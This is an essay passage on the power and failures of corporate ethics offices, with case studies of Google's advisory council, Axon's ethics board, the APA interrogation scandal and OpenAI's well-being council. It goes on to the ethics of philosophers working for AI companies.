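An ethics office copes with uncertainty if it helps the organisation deal with consequences that nobody can reliably foresee. A company developing an AI system doesn't know how people will use it, whom it will harm or how regulators will react. The office has to influence what the company builds or sells, not just discuss these worries. Lilly's ethicists did this on a small scale when their position on stem cells set out which collaborations scientists could pursue.

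Biddle and colleagues think that a good AI ethics office could be hard for an organisation to replace, because few people understand moral argument, know enough about AI to notice which technical choices matter morally, and can also work with engineers who are in a hurry. A commercial review board can have formal authority and still be easy to replace. Coast IRB could veto a drug trial, but a company that disliked the verdict could take the same trial to another board.

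This condition is hard to judge from outside. Chloé Bakalar, who had run the AI ethics programme at Meta, joined OpenAI as head of ethics in August 2025 and left in July 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型安全引发担忧 AI伦理负责人离职* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Financial Times*, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that she had been the company's only full-time ethicist and that it had not yet found a successor. She had worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI and whether machines could be conscious. She would have had power only if OpenAI couldn't find anyone as good, and the vacancy might instead mean that it could manage without an ethicist.

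The third condition is that the office is central to the work. It must be connected to what many other units do, and the organisation's main work must quickly suffer if the office stops. A research ethics committee is central because a hospital can't start a trial without its approval. An AI company could make its ethics office central by having it oversee new systems, placing ethicists in development teams, or having it train all the staff. Many ethics offices don't meet this condition, since a company could close them and its engineers would notice little difference.

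Outside pressure mostly determines whether a company depends on its ethics office. Biddle and colleagues describe three sources: customers and campaigners, governments, and people the organisation needs to keep, such as major investors or hard-to-replace workers who threaten to quit. Compliance officers, for example, gained influence when American judges began reducing fines for companies with effective compliance programmes. All three pressures are hard to sustain. Campaigners run short of money, politicians may depend on technology firms for donations, and executives who want to behave well also want to launch products on time.

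The theory explains how a unit gets its way, whatever its aims. Crozier's maintenance men used their position to protect their own independence. An ethics office could do the same, or could use its influence to help people who are doing wrong. So power alone does not make an office good, as Biddle and colleagues recognise in describing how offices fail.

### Four kinds of failing office

A symbolic office is one that a company advertises as effective but that does not influence decisions. Its members may be thoughtful and write excellent recommendations, but nobody has to follow them.

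An under-resourced ethics office has real power but covers too little of the organisation's work. It might review early research projects but never see finished products, or make an AI system's decisions easier to explain but lack the capacity to check whether they are fair. Lilly's bioethics committee was similarly limited. It served the research side of the company, while the illegal promotion of Zyprexa took place in sales.

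A selectively committed office enforces its rules until they become inconvenient. Biddle and colleagues imagine a company that requires an ethical review before it releases any AI system, but skips the review when a deadline is close and the team feels sure the system is safe. Something like this may have happened in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft disputed his account.

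A co-opted ethics office has real influence but uses it to protect misconduct. It might make sure researchers get proper consent from their subjects while helping to hide a scandal that would cost the organisation money. This kind of office is the most dangerous because its good work gives people a reason to trust it.

The idea of a symbolic office is older than AI. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations have many departments and procedures that seem to do little for their output because society expects respectable organisations to have them. Meeting that expectation brings legitimacy and resources. These structures often get in the way of daily work, so organisations separate the two in practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A school can display its certified teachers and its timetable while nobody looks closely at what happens in the classroom.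 To maintain this separation, organisations avoid inspecting their own results, and everyone assumes that colleagues are acting in good faith.

Decoupling can happen without anyone intending to deceive. An executive may create an ethics board because comparable companies have one, its members may work hard, and the engineers may carry on as before because nobody has told them what to do differently. An outsider who finds no cynical plan may wrongly conclude that the board is effective. Decoupling also explains why a company might know very little about its own ethics office, since checking whether the office changes anything could show that it doesn't.

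### What outsiders can ask

Biddle and colleagues offer three groups of questions for journalists, auditors or regulators to use. The first group is about whether the organisation has a genuine ethics office. Which values does the office promote, and are they specific to the organisation or vague enough to fit any? Does it issue requirements to research teams and justify them by those values? Can staff report problems to it in confidence?

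The second group of questions is about power. An investigator would ask whether any project needs the office's approval, whether the office has the right to refuse a project, and whether it has ever refused one. The last question is the most useful, because a right of refusal is easy to grant on paper. The investigator would also ask whether other units follow the office's rules and what would go wrong if it closed.

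The third group of questions is about resources and oversight, and helps to detect the other three failures. These questions cover the office's budget and staff numbers compared with those of the research side, its members' qualifications, what information it collects, who can dismiss a member, and whether employees who criticise the company risk breaking a confidentiality agreement. Co-option is the hardest failure to detect this way, because an office that covers up misconduct has no reason to answer truthfully.

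Companies can ignore questions about their ethics offices. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company which advertises its ethics takes on an obligation to answer critics in good faith, so its silence is some evidence of ethics-washing. They leave open whether a company that makes no such claims has to answer, and what its silence would show. They also allow that silence can mislead even when a company does advertise its ethics. A company may be silent because of a lawsuit or a trade secret. A company with a good publicity department can also answer fluently about an office that does nothing, so an answer that names a project the office stopped is better evidence of its power than any description of its procedures.

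### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help it apply its AI principles to questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It appointed eight outsiders, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who also worked on the EU's guidelines; the head of a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google would not pay them, and its research teams would be free to ignore their advice. Because the council would meet four times a year, its members would have depended on whatever Google chose to show them.

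More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google said the council couldn't function as the company wanted and dissolved it on 4 April, nine days after the announcement and before it had given any advice.

Biddle and colleagues treat the council as a good example of a symbolic office. This is a fair judgement of its design, since no project depended on its approval and closing it disrupted nothing, but nobody can know what it would have achieved.

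The employees who signed the petition had power that the council lacked, because Google relies on its engineers and can't quickly replace thousands of them. Staff protests had ended its work on Project Maven the year before. Biddle and colleagues list pressure from scarce workers among the things that can strengthen an ethics office, but here it closed the council.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and the body cameras that many American police officers wear. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Axon showed the members products it was still considering, which outsiders rarely see, and let them publish reports. The board could only advise, but its operating principles required Axon to consult it.

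The board's first report, in 2019, concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to use it. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technical limitations. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members also credited the board with Axon's decisions to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, promote legislation on licence-plate readers, and set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. They also said that Axon had rejected some of their advice.

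Axon also consulted the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. In the spring of 2022, after more than a year of discussion, the board voted eight to four against the trial and began writing a public report that would include the controls it wanted if Axon went ahead anyway.

That May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, without consulting the board, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon proposed to install them in schools and other public places, along with cameras that would stream live video. The board had never considered this use, and it had warned for years against constant surveillance. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the law professor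 who had chaired the board, said he had begged Smith not to go public without the consultation the rules required.

Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one person who had supported it also left. That person can't have objected to Taser drones as such, and must have cared more about being bypassed or about the much wider plan. Axon paused the project the same day. In *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Balsamo (2022) reports that Smith said he had meant to start a public conversation and called it unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

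That September, Axon appointed a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise on a limited number of products each year. The Markup found that an Axon executive led the council, that the company's website did not include the council's reports or operating principles, and that the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon declined to make council members available for interview. By Biddle and colleagues' standard, this is poor disclosure for a company that advertises its ethical advice.

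Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called it a limited trial of whether the technology works. In an Associated Press story carried by the Daily Herald, Smith described it as "early-stage field research", not a product launch, while Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Axon had followed the board's 2019 advice for six years, more than half of them after most of the board had left.

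### The American Psychological Association

The American Psychological Association (APA), a professional body, writes the code of ethics that many American states apply to psychologists. Its ethics office interprets the code and handles complaints. Stephen Behnke, who was trained in law and psychology, became the office's director in 2000.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US military used psychologists to advise on interrogating prisoners. When newspapers reported abuse at Guantánamo Bay, the American Psychological Association (APA) appointed a task force to decide whether psychologists could ethically take part. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. The task force met for three days in June 2005 and concluded that psychologists could help to keep interrogations safe, legal, ethical and effective. The APA's board used emergency powers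 to adopt the report within days, without waiting for the association's larger council.

In 2014, after a new book by the journalist James Risen renewed accusations of collusion, the APA hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. In his report of July 2015, which drew on the association's internal emails, Hoffman concluded that Behnke and other APA officials had secretly worked with officials at the Department of Defense to keep the guidelines from restricting the department more than its own rules already did. He also found that Behnke had coordinated with an army psychologist, Morgan Banks, to defeat members' later attempts to pass stricter rules, and that Behnke had a contract to help train interrogators that the APA's board hadn't known about. Hoffman thought the main motive was to win the department's favour, since it employed many psychologists.

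Hoffman concluded that the officials had good reason to suspect abuse and had avoided finding out, though he did not find that they knew of a programme of brutal interrogations. The office thus lacked information partly by choice, which is hard to detect with a list of questions about resources.

The people he named reject these findings. Behnke's lawyer said the report badly misrepresented Behnke's intentions. In 2017 Behnke, Banks, two other military psychologists and a former APA official sued Hoffman, his law firm and the APA for defamation. They argued that Hoffman had ignored military policies that already banned abusive interrogation by 2005, and that guidelines matching those policies were therefore not loose. They also said working with the military on the wording was an ordinary and open way to protect prisoners. A task force of the APA's own division of military psychologists made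 similar criticisms.

The argument about existing rules is serious because, if it is right, the guidelines may have protected prisoners better than Hoffman thought. But it does less to explain the private coordination against stricter rules. Both sides agree that the ethics director worked closely with military psychologists and had a large part in what the APA adopted, so the office had real influence, though if Hoffman is right, it was co-opted.

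The case also fits the theory of power unusually well. The Department of Defense wanted a profession's approval and had few other places to get it. In 2006 the main American associations of doctors and psychiatrists told their members not to take part directly in interrogations, and the Pentagon said it would prefer to use psychologists. This gave Behnke's office a chance to insist on strict conditions, but according to Hoffman, the office used its position to give the department what it wanted.

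After the report, Behnke lost his post and several senior officials left. In August 2015 the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations.

### OpenAI's expert council

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on healthy ways for people to use ChatGPT and its video app Sora. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six members, specialists in psychology, mental health, child development and computing, though press reports count eight. The company promised regular meetings but gave the council only an advisory role, stating, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

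OpenAI had already consulted some of the members informally about parental controls. According to the company, they helped it choose which controls to build first and made its warnings to parents of distressed teenagers more caring in tone.

A few hours after the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, which surprised his staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the council's members unanimously opposed this "adult mode" when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, but that OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead. The members expected erotic chats to make some people emotionally dependent on the program, and they thought minors would get round the age checks. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach",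 because some users had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to ChatGPT.

The worry about minors was well founded, because the system for estimating users' ages at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would affect around 12 million children and teenagers.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, and on 26 March it confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. In September there was still no launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica.

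The council got the outcome it wanted, but how much it contributed is doubtful. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) attributes the pressure to staff, who asked whether the feature suited the company's mission, and to investors, who feared for its reputation. OpenAI was also dropping side projects and announced the closure of its Sora app the same week. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers among those who pushed back.

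The council's advice does not seem to have been enough by itself, because OpenAI was still planning a launch after hearing it. But the company later said it wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before it decided, and emotional dependence was one of the council's two main objections. People with more influence may have then used the council's argument. Outsiders would need to see OpenAI's internal messages to know.

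### The cases side by side

The table treats Axon's two decisions separately, because the same board under the same rules got opposite results.

| Case | Appointment | Information | Authority | Advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Eight unpaid outsiders, chosen by Google | Four meetings a year | Advice only | None | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| Axon's board, 2019 | Outsiders, chosen by Axon | Products still under consideration | Advice only, with a duty to consult | No face recognition on body cameras | Axon agreed, then began a trial in 2025 |
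| Axon's board, 2022 | The same board, with twelve members | The narrow drone plan, but not the one for schools | The same, but Axon did not consult | No trial of Taser drones | Axon announced a wider plan, nine members resigned and it paused |
| APA ethics office, 2005 | A director employed by the association | Avoided learning of abuse, according to Hoffman | Interpreted the code and handled complaints | Psychologists may assist interrogations | The APA adopted this, then banned it in 2015 |
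| OpenAI's council, 2026 | Outside experts, chosen by OpenAI | A briefing after the company had announced its plan | Advice only | No erotic chats | OpenAI first went ahead, then shelved the plan |

In every case, the organisation chose the people who judged it. The most influential office also gave the advice that, if Hoffman is right, did the most harm.

The companies followed advice most readily when they had to give up least. Smith already had technical reasons to keep face recognition off Axon's cameras in 2019, and OpenAI could easily change the wording of a message to parents. Chief executives had personally announced the drone and erotic chat projects, and both companies carried on after hearing the objections. Five decisions are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that outsiders should give a board more credit when its company gave something up to follow its advice.

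### Can a board without power persuade?

Critics could object that Biddle and colleagues demand too much of an ethics office. An office that only puts up posters about social responsibility could do some good if a researcher who reads them thinks of a harm she would otherwise have missed. Biddle and colleagues accept this, but reply that an office without power is still merely performative, even though the company that runs it isn't necessarily ethics-washing.

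Axon's board supports the objection better than the posters do. It was easy to replace, since Axon had a new council within about three months, and it doesn't seem to have been central, because the company's main business went on without it. If an office must be both hard to replace and central to be more than symbolic, then Axon's board was only symbolic. But by its members' account the board changed several products, so that conclusion is plainly wrong about 2019.

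Biddle and colleagues could answer that the board must have had a little of each quality, since in their theory any amount above zero gives some power. This saves the theory but makes it less useful as a test, because almost every office is slightly hard to replace and slightly connected to other people's work, and so could count as having power.

The three conditions are better used to predict what will happen when following a board's advice would be expensive. A board can persuade a company that is undecided or has other reasons to agree. Once the company wants something badly, arguments alone may not be enough, and the board's influence then depends on whether the company would suffer by ignoring it. In 2019 Axon's board needed only to persuade the company. In 2022 it also needed power. The consultation rule might have given it some, but Axon could break the rule without penalty.

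Persuasion also leaves less evidence than a recorded veto, because an engineer who drops an idea after talking to an ethicist may never mention it. Outsiders will therefore tend to underrate offices that rely on persuasion, and companies can exploit this by saying that the real influence happens in private. A company can support that claim by publishing the advice it received and what it did about each point, as Axon's old board partly did in its reports.

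### Resignation as a form of power

Axon's board failed to stop the announcement by voting, citing the operating principles or pleading with the company in private. Axon paused the project on the day that nine members resigned. This looks like power by Dahl's definition, because the company did something it had just refused to do. The resignations may not have been the only cause, since the plan had already drawn wide criticism and the board had publicly rebuked it a few days earlier. But the timing and Smith's direct reply to the members in his statement suggest that the resignations mattered a great deal.

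The company couldn't easily replace the members' reputations. It had gained credibility from having well-known critics of police technology on its board, and their standing made their joint departure damaging. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, two of the nine, were prominent law professors, and all nine were free to explain why they were leaving. Unknown advisers bound by confidentiality agreements would have had much less effect by resigning.

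Advisers have also used this power to weaken statements. Floridi and Virginia Dignum, for example, got the EU's experts to cut a passage on long-term risks just by threatening to withdraw. Such a threat can be more useful than resigning because the adviser keeps the post and can threaten again, though the others will probably stop believing the threat if the adviser repeats it often.

The nine could resign only once, and doing so ended their access to Axon's plans and so their chance to warn legislators and the public. The council that replaced them was closer to management. In April 2023 Axon said that it still saw a future for robots carrying weapons meant to be less lethal than guns, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. But The Markup reported in September 2023 that Axon had not shipped any Taser drones, and a company spokesman said the greatest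 interest came from areas of public safety, without mentioning schools. The resignations seem to have delayed the drones and perhaps narrowed their intended use.

Calo concluded that ethics is good but needs the law behind it, because a company can override advice whenever enough money is at stake. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who had worked with the board, went further and said it was a problem that the public relies on companies to set up such boards at all.

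A lone resignation usually has less effect. Michael Wessells, a psychologist on the APA's task force, resigned in early 2006, but its policy stayed in place. Another member, Jean Maria Arrigo, did more damage to the policy by making public how the task force had worked, including its emails. Journalists and critics could use that material for years, whereas a resignation is news for a few days unless the person leaving reveals new facts.

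People who leave quietly exert no pressure. OpenAI made no announcement when Bakalar left, and she declined to comment to reporters. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) described her departure as one of several at a time of growing concern about safety, but nobody outside the company knows whether she objected to anything or simply wanted another job.

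## Whether a sincere ethicist should work for a company they doubt

An ethicist who doubts a company first has to decide whether to take the job, and may later have to decide whether to resign. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice faced by George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and has poor health, small children and no work. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will stay open and the post will go to a rival who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

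Williams thought that a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job, and that this was the wrong answer. An ethicist considering work for a company she doubts is in much the same position, except that she can do good only by working well, whereas George can do some good in the laboratory only by working less hard than his rival would. Her good work may also make the company's products easier to sell and its conduct harder to criticise.

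### If she refuses, someone else will do it

The older chemist's argument, applied to the ethicist, runs as follows:

1. If she refuses the post, the company will give it to someone else.
2. That person will do at least as much harm in it as she would.
3. So her refusal will not reduce the harm.
4. Taking a post is wrong only if refusing it would reduce the harm.
5. So it isn't wrong for her to take it.

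Candidates can rarely be as sure of the first premise as George was. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the post does 100 units of harm with the replacement in it, 90 with the ethicist in it, and 60 while it is empty, because the company then has no respected adviser to point to. If the company has a probability p of filling the post after she refuses, the expected harm is

100p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 40p

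This is less than 90 whenever p is below 0.75. So even if any replacement would certainly be worse, refusing is better unless the company has at least a 75% chance of finding one.

For philosophers that chance is usually high. *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), a post on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, notes that there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than jobs for them. But Leiter writes in another post, *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026), that few philosophers have real expertise in AI. A company that wants someone who understands its models may therefore have to wait, or settle for someone much worse.

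William MacAskill, who suggested a career in finance to Bankman-Fried, argued in a 2014 paper on career choice that someone who takes a morally controversial job and gives the salary away may do more good than someone in a blameless job. Part of his reasoning was that someone else would have done the controversial job anyway. The following year 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he had co-founded, said that it had put too much weight on this replaceability argument.

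Williams argued against the fourth premise. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for harm they fail to prevent as for harm they do, which Williams called negative responsibility. On this view, George is as responsible for what his zealous rival would do in the job as for what he would do in it himself. Williams thought each person is specially responsible for what he does himself. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and the utilitarian asks him to set that aside as soon as someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's deepest convictions and his actions.

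Integrity in this sense protects bad convictions as well as good ones, since the rival may be just as devoted to his weapons. Critics also call George self-indulgent, because he keeps his hands clean while someone else makes the weapons deadlier. Williams answered in a later essay that a man who refuses because of what the weapons do to people is thinking about those people. He is self-indulgent only if he refuses for the sake of his self-image.

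Williams accepted that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In a companion case, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but offers to free the rest if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim probably should. An ethicist can therefore accept everything Williams says about George and still join a company she doubts, if enough depends on it.

### Influence from inside

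The ethicist may have a more ambitious reason than George had, because she hopes to improve the company:

1. The company will make decisions that matter a great deal, and outsiders can't affect many of them.
2. As an employee, she would change some of those decisions for the better.
3. Working there won't spoil her judgement.
4. The good she does will outweigh the harm in the rest of her work and in the credibility she lends the company.
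5. So she should join.

People often combine this argument with the replacement argument, but the two are hard to reconcile. If she would have special influence in the job, it matters whether the company gets her, so she cannot also say that anyone could do it. To use both arguments, she has to claim that the company could easily fill the post, but only with somebody noticeably worse. That is sometimes true, but it is also flattering to believe.

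The second premise is false if the ethics office has no power. Before she signs anything, a candidate can ask the company the questions in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, above all whether the office has ever stopped a project.

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked in the White House and the State Department, showed how the third premise can fail. In a 1968 *Atlantic* article on the Vietnam War, he described officials who privately doubted the war but kept quiet on one issue so that their superiors would listen to them on the next. He called this the effectiveness trap. He also described how the colleagues of George Ball, a senior diplomat who argued against escalation, made him their official devil's advocate and invited him to speak from time to time. Everyone felt that the case against the war had received a fair hearing, and the escalation continued.

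An ethicist caught in this trap has trouble recognising it because saving one's influence is sometimes right. Brock thought it was when he let the commissioners keep a bad argument that protected patients. But an ethicist can give the same reason every time, so one who relies on it should be able to name an occasion when she used the influence she had saved.

The economist Albert Hirschman drew on Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), but he also warned that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so it loses the criticism it most needs. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Mini-Heap*, a list of links for philosophers, that more than 4,000 lawyers have left the US Justice Department since President Trump's second term began. He describes the dilemma as whether to resign and avoid complicity or to stay and resist where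 one can. The figure doesn't show how many lawyers left for reasons of conscience. If many did, each lawyer who stays has fewer colleagues to support them in refusing an improper order.

### Degrees of complicity

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by contributing to what someone else does. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin analysed it in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. People who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps and diverted aid. The charity's French section withdrew at the end of that year, while other sections stayed months longer to treat the refugees. Lepora and Goodin argue that aid workers in such camps can be complicit and still be right to stay, because the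 good they do may outweigh the wrong they contribute to.

Lepora and Goodin hold that a helper's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributes, and whether the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim. For an ethicist, much depends on how central her contribution is, what she knows or should know about its use, and whether she can undo it before anyone suffers harm. Their idea of a contribution also answers the replacement argument, because help counts if the wrong could have depended on it, even if someone else was ready to supply the same help. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if the gang had a second driver waiting.

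An ethicist might write the policy under which a company sells a surveillance program. Her work is central if customers or regulators would not accept the program without a policy. She knows what the text requires but may know little about how the sales staff apply it. She can't undo her contribution, because the company owns the text and can keep quoting it after she leaves. Wessells was in a similar position on the American Psychological Association's task force, since the policy remained in place after he resigned.

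An ethicist who only lends her name, by sitting on a board that meets four times a year, contributes less to any one decision and may think her share is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" describes a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice any one bandit's theft, but the villagers still go hungry. Similarly, ten respected advisers can together make a company look trustworthy, though the public would not have missed any one of them.

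Ignorance is a poor excuse for this adviser, since she could have asked what the company wasn't showing her. But she can undo more of her contribution than the policy writer can, by publicly withdrawing her name, as nine members of Axon's ethics board did.

An ethicist who stays to object does not contribute to a wrong by objecting to it, but she rarely spends all her time objecting. She also reviews products, trains staff and perhaps speaks to journalists. Executives can cite her objections as proof that they heard both sides, as Ball's colleagues did. She knows more than an outside adviser, so she has less excuse for whatever she does contribute. However, she may still be able to stop the harm before it happens, which counts heavily in her favour provided she sometimes succeeds.

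### What ethics staff say about the work

The 17 people whom Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed for their 2019 paper had to fit their work to three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that clever engineers could work out ethics for themselves, that technology could solve most problems, and that a company could do only what the market allowed. An ethics owner who wanted results therefore had good reason to propose a checklist or a software tool rather than abandoning a profitable product.

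*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which Sanna Ali and three colleagues based on 25 interviews, found similar obstacles. Companies put product launches first and rewarded what staff could measure, but ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to persuade people. With little formal backing, they took a personal risk whenever they raised a concern, and those from marginalised backgrounds felt that risk most.

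David Gray Widder and colleagues studied software engineers more generally in *It's About Power* (2023), using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews from five continents. Some respondents worried about simple bugs and others about whether their industry should exist. Even these relatively powerful employees often couldn't resolve their concerns, because they feared for their livelihoods or their employers' incentives conflicted with those concerns.

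These samples are small and include only people willing to talk, so they can't show how common such experiences are. But they show that an employee can have access, expertise and sympathetic colleagues and still lack influence, which counts against the second premise of the influence argument.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) tries to explain why this happens by comparing Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. Unlike ethics-washing, which concerns what a company tells outsiders, suppression can occur even when everyone in the company is sincere. Frimpong concludes that competition weakened oversight at all four companies by shortening review time, dividing responsibility among many departments and leaving ethics staff unable to take their objections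 higher.

The distinction is useful, but the evidence for the conclusion is thin. Frimpong coded only public documents, without interviews or internal records, and chose companies partly because they had already had public disputes over ethics, so the study was likely to find disputes. The study includes no company under weak competitive pressure, so it can't show that competition was the cause. Frimpong acknowledges that conflict was less visible at Microsoft but still counts it as support. The best-known episode at Google, the dismissal of two researchers, happened nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT intensified the race that Frimpong blames.

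### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. By late 2020 Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from internet text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She replied that she would agree on a leaving date unless the company met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She also wrote to a staff mailing list criticising how Google treated its minority employees. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

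Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and was submitted for review only a day before the deadline. Thousands of Google employees and academics signed a letter supporting Gebru. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company.

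Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying that she had broken its security rules and moved confidential documents out of the company.

Whether or not Gebru's ultimatum amounted to a resignation, the paper's subject should interest other ethicists. Google had put two well-known critics of biased AI in charge of a team, and the break came when they criticised the kind of model that its search engine already used. Managers could end Gebru's employment but couldn't stop the paper, because two of its authors were at the University of Washington. It appeared in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and became one of the most cited works in AI ethics.

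### Philosophers at AI companies

Five years later, AI companies are competing for philosophers. The philosophy news site *Daily Nous* lists some of them in *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026). At Anthropic they include Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion, and in July Harvey Lederman announced that he was joining them to work on "alignment and character". Google DeepMind has Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas. Askell leads the team responsible for Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, and Gabriel leads DeepMind's work on AI and morality.

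Other philosophers work for AI companies part-time. Samuel Elgin, commenting under the list, says he gives a program a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument, and writes the company a note on how well it reasoned. Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy, recalls an earlier wave of such work. After his doctorate, he worked for a year as an "ontological engineer" at Cycorp, which spent decades trying to write human common sense into formal logic.

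Nobody seems to know how many such jobs there are. Benjamin Sutherland, whose article in *The Economist* prompted much of the coverage, says in WEKU's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026) that he couldn't get good numbers. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026), said only that the company had hired "a whole bunch". The *Daily Nous* post and its comments name about 15 people with philosophical training who now work at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta, one of them as a lawyer. The list depends on who wrote in, so the true number is probably higher.

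Larger figures in the press mostly don't count philosophers employed at AI companies. Sam Altman spoke of "hundreds of moral philosophers". The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* describes them as employed by OpenAI, but the writer H. Mustafa Akyol says in The Philosopher's *Your Sunday Read* (2026) that the company only consulted them while drafting the principles behind ChatGPT. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* repeats a statistic that 5.1% of philosophy graduates were unemployed in 2024, against 7% of computer science graduates, but that covers graduates in every kind of work. Aaron Kagan, a philosopher who has worked at Google and Meta, challenges the idea of a new career path in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, a guest post on *Daily Nous*. A doctoral student in AI ethics commented under the site's list that most jobs at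 AI companies seemed to require programming skills.

Universities may well offer more of this work than companies do. More than 20% of job advertisements in academic philosophy now mention AI, according to an analysis by Charles Lassiter that Leiter Reports cites. For now, a philosopher who leaves an AI company can look for work at a university.

Some critics think the companies mainly want the philosophers' reputations. The Week reports a fear that hiring them suggests to the public that the models are advanced enough to need serious thinkers and that the companies care about safety. Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, shares the worry about superficial ethics, but he argues in *Expert Comment* (2026) that criticism of AI can become a way for people to hide their own responsibility for the values these systems embody. If so, a philosopher who refuses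 every offer and denounces ethics-washing from a university may still bear some responsibility for those values.

Akyol fears that companies will mistake compliance for ethics, so that philosophers spend their days on audits, checklists and risk registers and stop asking who chose the requirements. His worry applies whoever pays them and even if nobody has bad motives. He calls someone who asks whether a framework is justified a thinker, and someone who helps to implement it more efficiently a "hinker". Luciano Floridi has proposed that philosophers hold university and company posts at once, keeping their chair and their right to publish and dissent. Lederman comes close to this arrangement, since he says he will go on teaching while he works at Anthropic. Akyol replies that a secure chair protects what philosophers may say but doesn't stop the daily work from changing what they think about.

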